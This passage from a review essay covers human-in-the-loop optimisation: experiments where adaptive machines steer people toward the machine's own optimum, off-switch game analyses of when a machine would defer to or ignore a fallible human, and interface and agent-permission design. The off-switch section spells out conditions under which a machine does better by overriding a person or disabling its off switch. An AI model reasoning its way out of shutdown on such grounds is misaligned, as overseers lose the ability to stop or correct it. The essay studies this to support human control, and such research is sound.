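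In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested such rules on people. In each of three experiments, 20 online participants moved a cursor to make a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height showed their cost, which depended on the cursor's position $h$ and on a hidden number $m$ that the machine chose. The machine had its own, different cost.

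In the first experiment, the machine adjusted $m$ during each trial to lower its own cost. At the slowest setting, $m$ stayed fixed, and participants settled near the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its number alone. At the fastest setting, $m$ copied $h$, so participants moved both numbers by moving $h$, and they did better. By the paper's formula, the person's cost is 0.144 at the first outcome and 0.080 at the second. A machine that reacts quickly can therefore give the person the lead, even when it is minimising only its own cost.

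In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it and chose its best reply. This also favoured the participants, though the shift in their actions was not statistically significant.

In the third, the machine varied how strongly $m$ reacted to $h$. It tried two strengths, moved towards the one that lowered its own cost, and repeated this for ten rounds. By the end, its cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible, which occurs at $h=m=0$. When $m$ is $5/11$ of $h$, the person's cost is lowest at $h=0$, and therefore $m=0$, so participants who minimised their own cost also minimised the machine's.

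These participants changed the bar with every movement, but they lacked effective control. If the researchers had given them a different cost to minimise, the machine would presumably have searched for another strength that led them to the same point. However, they were not much worse off. Their cost at the machine's optimum is 0.096, which is higher than when the machine copied them but lower than when it stood still. A person can therefore lose control and still get a better result than in some set-ups where the machine steers less.

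### A machine that finds the person's optimum

*A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) uses a related method to serve the person. The machine keeps an estimate of the best $h$ and $m$ and updates it from the person's actions, without being given the person's cost function or reconstructing it.

In the simplest version, each round has two trials. In one, the machine holds $m$ at its current estimate and records where the person settles. In the other, it changes $m$ one for one with $h$, so the person can move both. Suppose the person's cost is $\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac12m^2$, which is lowest when both are 0, and the machine's estimates are 0 for $h$ and 0.6 for $m$. With $m$ held at 0.6, the person stays at $h=0$ and the cost is 0.18. When $m$ changes with $h$, the person shifts to $h=-0.3$, which lowers $m$ to 0.3 and halves the cost. The machine takes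 0.3 as its new estimate for $m$. Each round halves the error in this way.

The researchers tested the simplest version on 80 people, from eight starting points, and versions with more dimensions on another 60. Over ten rounds, the machine's estimates consistently approached the person's optimum. In the example game above, the method would cut the person's cost from 0.89 to about 0.18 in ten rounds, starting from the outcome where each side acts in its own interest.

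Isa and colleagues point out that they themselves chose the quantity to be minimised. They showed it as a circle that participants had to keep small, so everyone could always see whether the result was improving. An artist has no such measure of progress and may not yet know what they want.

Participants in both studies had much the same task, which was to move a cursor to shrink a shape. They could not tell from the screen whether the machine was working towards their optimum or its own. To know who controls the result, someone has to inspect the machine's objective and learning rule, because the person can't infer them from doing the task.

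### Whether the machine would let itself be stopped

Suppose designers have built a machine whose only goal is to benefit the person. It might still resist being stopped if it thinks the person is about to make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when it would defer. The machine has a possible action in mind. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the machine off. Their argument for waiting has these premises:

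1. The machine wants only to maximise the person's utility.
2. It is uncertain whether the action would help or harm the person.
3. The person knows which it is, and allows the action only if it would help.
4. Waiting costs nothing, and the person's decision is the machine's only further source of information.

If the action is worth $U$ to the person and switching off is worth 0, waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, because the person blocks every harmful action. This is never less than $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$, the value of the best choice the machine can make on its own. So the machine has no reason to disable its off switch, and it has a reason to wait if the action could either help or harm the person.

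For example, if the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, acting at once is worth $6-4=2$ on average. Waiting is worth 6, since the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

The third premise is the weakest. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times10-0.4e\times10=6-10e,$$

which falls to 2 at $e=0.4$. Beyond that, the machine does better by ignoring the person. More generally, if the action is good with a probability $p$ of at least one half, waiting is better only when $e<1-p$. The machine defers as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A machine that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

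People rarely misjudge good and bad actions equally often, and when they approve too readily, asking them adds little. Someone who allows 97% of good actions and 86% of bad ones, roughly the rates reported for Anthropic's coding agent, raises the value only from 2 to about 2.4. Fatigue would reduce that gain further.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. They also warn against making a machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because it would then serve the person less well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of machine beliefs and human errors.

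Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a version of the off-switch game that is close to human-in-the-loop optimisation. Their machine uses a Gaussian process to learn a person's utility from comparisons, then decides whether to try something new, such as a risotto recipe, or ask first. They confirm that the machine will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. This is a problem for human-in-the-loop optimisation, because each answer makes the optimiser more certain and so gives it less reason to let a fallible person overrule it.

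*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. In its model, a machine may disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational, because it has information the person lacks. The machine always defers to a better-informed person and never to a less-informed one, but giving the person more information can sometimes make it defer less. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models the case in which each side knows something the other doesn't.

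The first premise also matters, because many real systems pursue ratings or clicks instead of the person's utility. *The Oversight Game* (2025) derives deference from rewards that the machine learns rather than from uncertainty about the person, so deference depends on whether the designers chose the rewards well. The original game also treats the person's utility as fixed. A machine that could change what people want might lead them to allow an action they would once have blocked, and the argument for waiting does not protect against this.

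### Whether both sides must adapt

In the closing reflections of the thesis, Ou gives three conditions for ending the search efficiently. The person and the machine need a common goal and must both adapt, especially if one of them has no settled preference. They must have the same complete information. Both must also be rational enough to choose a move close to the best one available at each step.

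Ou does not test these conditions, and the experiments on adaptive machines suggest that complete information is not always necessary. The machine built by Isa and colleagues found the person's optimum without access to the person's cost. However, the participants had a clear goal and could see how well they were doing.

A person who adapts to a machine might end up wanting whatever it can supply, so requiring both sides to adapt can conflict with human control. Whether it does depends on what the person changes. An artist who learns to rate more consistently, or who lowers their expectations after learning that no setting keeps every edge clean, has adapted without giving up control. But an artist who gives up a goal only because the optimiser never showed a version that met it has lost some control, even if the search then ends quickly and the optimiser's choice matches the artist's.

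Who controls the result depends on whose goal the machine serves, not on whether both sides adapt. Both sides adapted when Chasnov and colleagues steered people to the machine's optimum, and also when Isa and colleagues brought the machine to the person's. When the person and machine share a goal, the person therefore has control only if the goal comes from them and they can revise it.

Sharing all information has a drawback too. In the off-switch game, a machine that knows exactly what the person wants has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. This does little harm if the machine is right, but a machine that is wrongly certain of what the person wants would also not defer. The person's power to stop or correct the machine should therefore not depend on how certain the machine is.

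## Design choices and the evidence for them

People can correct an optimiser only if the interface lets them. The 3D system offered artists only ratings and a reset button, so an artist who changed their goal had to either mislead the optimiser or start again. Researchers have since proposed many better tools but tested few of them separately.

| Design choice | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
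|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline of results, with undo | Losing a good result; answers that no longer apply | Tested together with other features | Undo can delete valid answers |
| Showing whether the optimiser is exploring or refining | Confusion when proposals get worse | Proposed | The label may influence the rating |
| Repeating earlier results | Unnoticed slips and drift | Proposed for the loop; used in one rating study | Fewer new results |
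| Highlighting differences | Overlooked flaws | Proposed | Large differences may hide important ones |
| Suggestions beside manual controls | Loss of initiative | Demonstrated on three kinds of task | The program has to guess the goal |
| Requests in ordinary language | No way to say what to try next | Tested with simulated results | Weaker search |
| Limits that the person draws on the search | The same | Tested with simulated results | More mental work |
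| Editable objective, with confirmation of changes | Drift and induced drift | Proposed | More questions |
| Stopping and resuming | Fatigue and premature termination | Proposed | The goal may change during the break |

### Going back, repeating and highlighting

Ou and colleagues end their study of the 3D system by proposing four remedies, none of which they tested. They expect one of these, the timeline of saved results, to reduce artists' fear of losing a good version.

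The closest later test is *FontCraft* (Tatsukawa, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a font-design tool for beginners. The optimiser proposes a range of letter shapes, the user moves a slider to the one they like best, and the optimiser uses that choice to propose the next range. A history panel shows every step. If the user goes back two steps, the program deletes the last two choices from its data, so the panel also works as an undo button.

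Ten people copied two given fonts using FontCraft and a simpler tool with only the slider and a reset button. Seven called the history panel useful. One used it to return to a font he had liked better, and another said it made him more confident about trying something new. On an automatic measure of visual similarity, the letters made with FontCraft were about 5% closer to one target font and 4% closer to the other than those made with the simpler tool.

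It's unclear how much of this the history panel explains, because FontCraft also accepted descriptions in words, offered ready-made fonts as starting points and copied a style from one letter to the rest. Undo should also help most when people change their goal, and the participants had no reason to do so because they were copying a fixed target.

Deleting the latest answers is also a crude way to handle a change of goal. Suppose an artist decides in round six that low polygon counts matter less than they thought, and goes back to the end of round three. The program then deletes everything from rounds four and five, including comparisons in which one version was better in every respect. It keeps the answers from round one that favoured light models, even though those no longer apply. Artists should be able to restore an old version without deleting any answers.

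Another remedy is to show results from earlier rounds again and check whether the ratings agree. Ou and colleagues point out that this check assumes stable preferences, so a changed rating is not necessarily a mistake. The 3D system compares versions only within a round, so a repeat also gives the program a direct link between rounds, even when the rating doesn't change. However, giving one of the four places to a repeat from round two onwards reduces the number of new versions in a four-round search from 16 to 13.

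Highlighting what has changed between rounds should help artists notice flaws. Highlighting differences within a round would make sense too. Artist A might then have noticed that two heads he rated 4 and 1 were identical. But highlighting would not have revealed the fault on the back of the wheel unless the program also turned the wheel round. Ou and colleagues would also have liked artists to mark which part of a model led to their rating. If the artist had marked only the tyre, the optimiser's designers could have seen that a rating of 5 did not cover the back.

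### Designing with and without an optimiser

The remaining remedy is to show whether the optimiser is exploring or refining. The best evidence that people need this comes from Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques*. They asked 40 novice designers to tune a method for touching distant objects in virtual reality. The virtual hand follows the real one up to a distance $D$ from the shoulder. When the real hand is at a greater distance $r$, the virtual hand moves ahead of it, to

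$$r+k(r-D)^2.$$

The designers had to choose $D$, $k$, and the timing and strength of a vibration that signals contact. They wanted people to reach targets quickly without overshooting them.

Half the designers adjusted the four settings themselves with sliders, for up to an hour. The other half tested 40 designs proposed by a Bayesian optimiser, then picked three from the best trade-offs it had found. Each formal test of a design consisted of touching 36 targets. The optimiser learned from the measured times and overshoots, not from the designers' opinions.

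The optimiser's designs had an average overshoot of 1.5 cm, compared with 2.2 cm for the designs people made themselves. The average time per target was 1,185 milliseconds with the optimiser's designs and 1,120 with people's own. Chan and colleagues report that only the difference in overshoot was significant, and conclude that the optimiser led to somewhat better designs. But a rough calculation from their averages gives p-values of about .03 for overshoot and .07 for time, so the optimiser's designs may have been more accurate but slower, rather than better overall.

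Practice may also explain some of the difference, because participants tested their own final designs. By then, those with the optimiser had touched 1,440 targets in formal tests, while those without it had touched about 450. The second group had also tried many designs informally, so the real gap in practice was probably smaller.

People using the optimiser explored about 1.5 times as many regions of the possible settings as the designers who worked alone, several of whom said they had spent most of their time fine-tuning. People with the optimiser also reported less mental demand and effort, although they worked for an average of 78 minutes, compared with 52 for those working alone. Satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly.

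However, they felt much less in charge and less like owners of the result. One wanted to reduce one setting but had no way to tell the optimiser. Another had to test designs he was sure would fail. Two said the AI should take responsibility for the outcome. They were right to feel they had little control, since the optimiser offered them an average of only 3.3 designs from which to pick three.

The designers expected every proposal to improve on the last. When one was worse, some thought the optimiser was broken, while others blamed their own performance. Ten said they wanted some kind of explanation. Chan and colleagues therefore proposed the same display as Ou and colleagues, though neither group tested it.

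A simple version would label a proposal "exploring" whenever the program predicts it will be worse than the current favourite. In the earlier example of expected improvement, only the wild candidate, estimated at 0.3 below the favourite, would get the label. People might mark down anything labelled "exploring" without looking at it properly. Researchers could check for this by showing the same proposals with and without the label.

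### Answers that steer the optimiser

People who can see what an optimiser is doing can manipulate it. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) showed 21 people a curve and asked them to help an optimiser find its highest point. The optimiser had no access to the curve, so it picked a position and the participant reported the height there, truthfully or not. The screen also showed the optimiser's estimate of the whole curve and how uncertain that estimate was.

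The optimiser always chose the position with the highest sum of estimated height and uncertainty for its next question. For example, this sum might be 0.7 near a low hill and 0.6 in an unexplored region that contains the real peak. The current question is about a position beside that region, where the true height is 0.3. If the participant reports 0.7 instead, the estimates nearby go up, and the sum in the unexplored region may rise above 0.7. If it does, the optimiser searches there and finds the peak sooner.

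Many participants did something like this. Their answers were wrong by an average of 19.7 on a scale where 100 is the largest possible distortion, but they still scored significantly better than an optimiser given only true heights. Participants who knew about Bayesian optimisation were no better overall, but seemed to improve faster. In a small pilot that didn't display the optimiser's estimates, people were much less able to steer.

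These participants could see the peak, which an artist usually can't, but the interface only let them report heights, so they couldn't point to it. The study therefore shows that people will distort their answers to pass on information the interface doesn't let them enter directly. It doesn't show that steering helps someone who is still looking for the best result.

A program that takes such answers literally can go wrong even when the steering works. Suppose an artist gives a mediocre version a 5 because it has clean edges and they want to see more of those. The program records the version as excellent and, if the search ends there, may return it as the best result. A stopping rule may also end the search too early because the recorded rating is so high. If the program reuses the ratings for other artists, the exaggeration carries over to their searches. None of this could lower the participants'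 scores in the experiment, because Colella and colleagues scored them on the true height of the best position the optimiser had queried.

Colella and colleagues suggest that future systems should anticipate steering. A program could, for example, correct for exaggeration, but it would then misread anyone who answers honestly. Giving people separate controls for "I like this" and "show me more like this" would be safer. The artist could then ask for clean edges without giving a false rating.

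### Suggestions, requests and limits

Koyama and Goto (2022) object that asking designers for judgements turn by turn deprives them of the initiative and stops them from using what they know to explore freely. In their *BO as Assistant*, the designer adjusts sliders as usual while the program tracks the adjustments, estimates the designer's goal and offers suggestions. The designer can use a suggestion at any time or ignore them all.

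Learning from slider movements lets a designer who knows which setting to reduce show this by reducing it. It also requires no extra answers, so it should be less tiring than constant questions. However, slider movements are ambiguous. A designer may stop at a setting because they like it, because it puzzles them or because they were interrupted. A direct comparison at least identifies which results the person was judging.

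Koyama and Goto demonstrated the method on photo colours, 3D shapes and surface materials, which shows that one program can make suggestions for very different tasks. Researchers have to compare the method with other ways of working to find out whether people get better results when they keep the initiative.

*Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (Niwa, Koyama and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with a different tool. Eighteen people with experience related to interface design adjusted five features of a web app, such as text size and the density of adverts. Each person worked once with sliders alone, once with an optimiser that allowed no adjustments, and once with sliders plus a text box for requests to the optimiser. For each request, the optimiser generated eight candidates, and a language model picked the best fit and explained its choice.

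The optimiser that allowed no adjustments found significantly better sets of trade-offs than either the text box or sliders alone. The text box did not significantly improve on sliders alone (p = .071 after correction). But people felt more in control with the text box than with the optimiser alone, and about as much in control as with sliders. Twelve of the 18 participants liked the text box best.

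This suggests that giving designers control weakens the search, but the study probably exaggerates the effect. The test results came from formulas rather than real users, so a designer's knowledge of users helped only if it happened to match the formulas. Niwa and colleagues also measured success by how well a person's designs covered the whole range of good trade-offs. One participant asked the program to ignore revenue and prioritise user ratings. Someone who does that can get exactly the design they want and still score badly, because they have deliberately neglected part of the range.

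In a second study, 12 people compared the text box with an earlier tool that lets designers mark ranges of settings for the optimiser to avoid. The text box took less effort, but people felt more in control when they could mark ranges themselves. Neither tool led to significantly better designs or more trust than the other, and eight of the 12 people preferred the text box.

The difference in felt control makes sense, because people could see the forbidden ranges on the screen but couldn't easily check whether the optimiser was following a written request. One participant estimated that it had followed about half of the requests. The language model could pick only from the eight candidates, so when someone asked for a score of at least 80 and no candidate was expected to reach it, the model had to pick one that was expected to fall short. The program should show when this happens, so that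 the artist can relax the request or ask for another eight candidates.

### An objective that people can read and change

People used the text box mainly to describe the results they wanted. Of 187 requests in the two studies, 170 mentioned an outcome and only 31 mentioned a particular setting. A request affected only which candidate the language model picked, because the optimiser's own model learned only from the test results.

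A program could instead keep a written objective that the person can edit. Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) propose something similar for complex tasks such as programming in *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation*. The person and the AI share a draft at several levels of detail, such as a description in words, a diagram and the code. The person can state preferences in words or edit the draft directly, and the AI should learn from both. For example, if the person replaces a fixed number with a variable in one place, the AI should do the same elsewhere. Dutta and colleagues illustrate the framework with a case study but describe several of its research problems as unsolved.

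For the 3D artist, the objective might be "at most 50,000 polygons, no faulty geometry, and a weight of 0.6 on visual quality". Every acceptable version must meet the polygon limit, while the weight sets a trade-off between visual quality and other goals. If the artist raises the limit to 60,000, the program can immediately bring back saved versions that were slightly over the old limit, without asking for new ratings.

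The weight is harder for an artist to state. The artist may not have thought about it and may just accept the program's estimate, in which case the program in effect sets the objective. The program should make the number meaningful by showing the artist two versions whose order depends on it, such as X and Y from the earlier example, whose order flips at a weight of $4/7$ (about 0.57).

The same threshold can limit how often the program asks for confirmation. The program doesn't need to interrupt the artist when its estimate of the weight moves from 0.40 to 0.50, because Y is still the better version. If the estimate moves from 0.50 to 0.65, the program would recommend X instead, so it should ask whether the artist's goal has changed. The experiment with forbidden ranges gives this idea some indirect support, since people felt more in control when they could see and edit the instructions,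 though it also suggests that editing them takes effort.

If the artist can pause and resume a search, the program needs to save the objective and the artist's answers as well as the versions. The artist may return with a different goal, so the program should resume by showing the current favourite and a close rival again.

### Agents that act between questions

These tools become more important when an agent acts by itself between questions to the user. An artist can return to an old version of a model, but a developer can't unsend an email or recover a deleted file that nobody has copied. The agent therefore has to save a copy of whatever it is about to change, so that the change can be undone. If an action can't be undone, the agent should wait for approval.

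Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject plans far more often than single permission requests, which suggests that people delegate more thoughtfully when they approve or reject a whole plan. The plan is therefore a good place to state which files and accounts the agent may use, what it must not touch and when the task is finished.

People approving one command at a time are bad at keeping the agent within those limits, and Anthropic's automatic check, though much better, also misses some cases. It is safer to give the agent no access to anything outside the plan and to use the automatic check to catch mistakes within it. Both measures depend on the plan being right, because an agent can do a lot of damage with files it is allowed to change.

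The number of times people interrupt an agent or take over from it is hard to interpret without knowing why they did so. Few interruptions may mean that the agent is working well or that nobody is watching. A developer may take over to correct a mistake or because they realised they gave the wrong instructions. The agent should keep the developer's edits and ask, if necessary, whether they apply to the rest of the task.

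### One session from start to finish

Suppose a customer orders a 3D model of a pump for a game, with at most 50,000 polygons. The artist enters this limit into a program and writes that the front edges must be clean. The program shows two versions and asks whether "clean" means regular edges or few edges. The artist picks regular edges.

In round one, the program shows four very different versions, all labelled "exploring". The artist ranks three and reports being unable to compare the fourth with them. The artist then saves the best version, A, which has 48,000 polygons.

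In round two, the artist sees A again with three new versions, all worse than A. The label warns the artist that this may happen, so they don't conclude that the optimiser is broken. They use the sliders to try an idea of their own and get B, which has better edges but 56,000 polygons. The program saves B and marks it as over the limit.

In round three, A appears again with three new versions, and the artist now ranks cleaner models above lighter ones. The program's estimate of how much weight the artist gives to quality has changed enough that it would now recommend a different version. The program repeats a pair from round one and adds a good light model of a kind it has shown too little, to check whether its own proposals caused the change. The artist still prefers the cleaner models and confirms the new goal.

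But the customer controls the polygon limit, so the artist can't raise it just because they now care more about edges. The artist pauses the search and asks the customer, who replies the next morning that players will see the pump in close-up and allows 60,000 polygons.

The artist changes the limit, and B becomes acceptable without another round. The program drops the comparisons that depended on the old compromise and keeps the rest. It shows A and B side by side, and the artist chooses B.

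In round four, the program shows the artist B and three new versions, none of which the artist likes better. It estimates that another round would add less than the artist said would make a round worthwhile, so it recommends stopping. Before accepting, the artist looks at the highlighted differences between B and the original pump and sees that a bolt on the back has merged with the casing.

The program has no information about whether players will walk round the pump. The artist knows the game and decides that they will. The artist could reject B and continue the search, but expects that fixing the bolt by hand will take five minutes, so they stop the search and fix it.

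In this invented session, where every tool works as intended, the search took four rounds and showed 13 new versions, plus the one the artist made. Besides rating versions, the artist had to explain what "clean" meant, confirm a change of goal, choose between A and B, and respond to a recommendation to stop. To test whether the extra questions are worth the effort, researchers could give some artists the full set of tools and others only ratings and a reset button, then ask customers to judge the finished models without knowing which artists had which tools.
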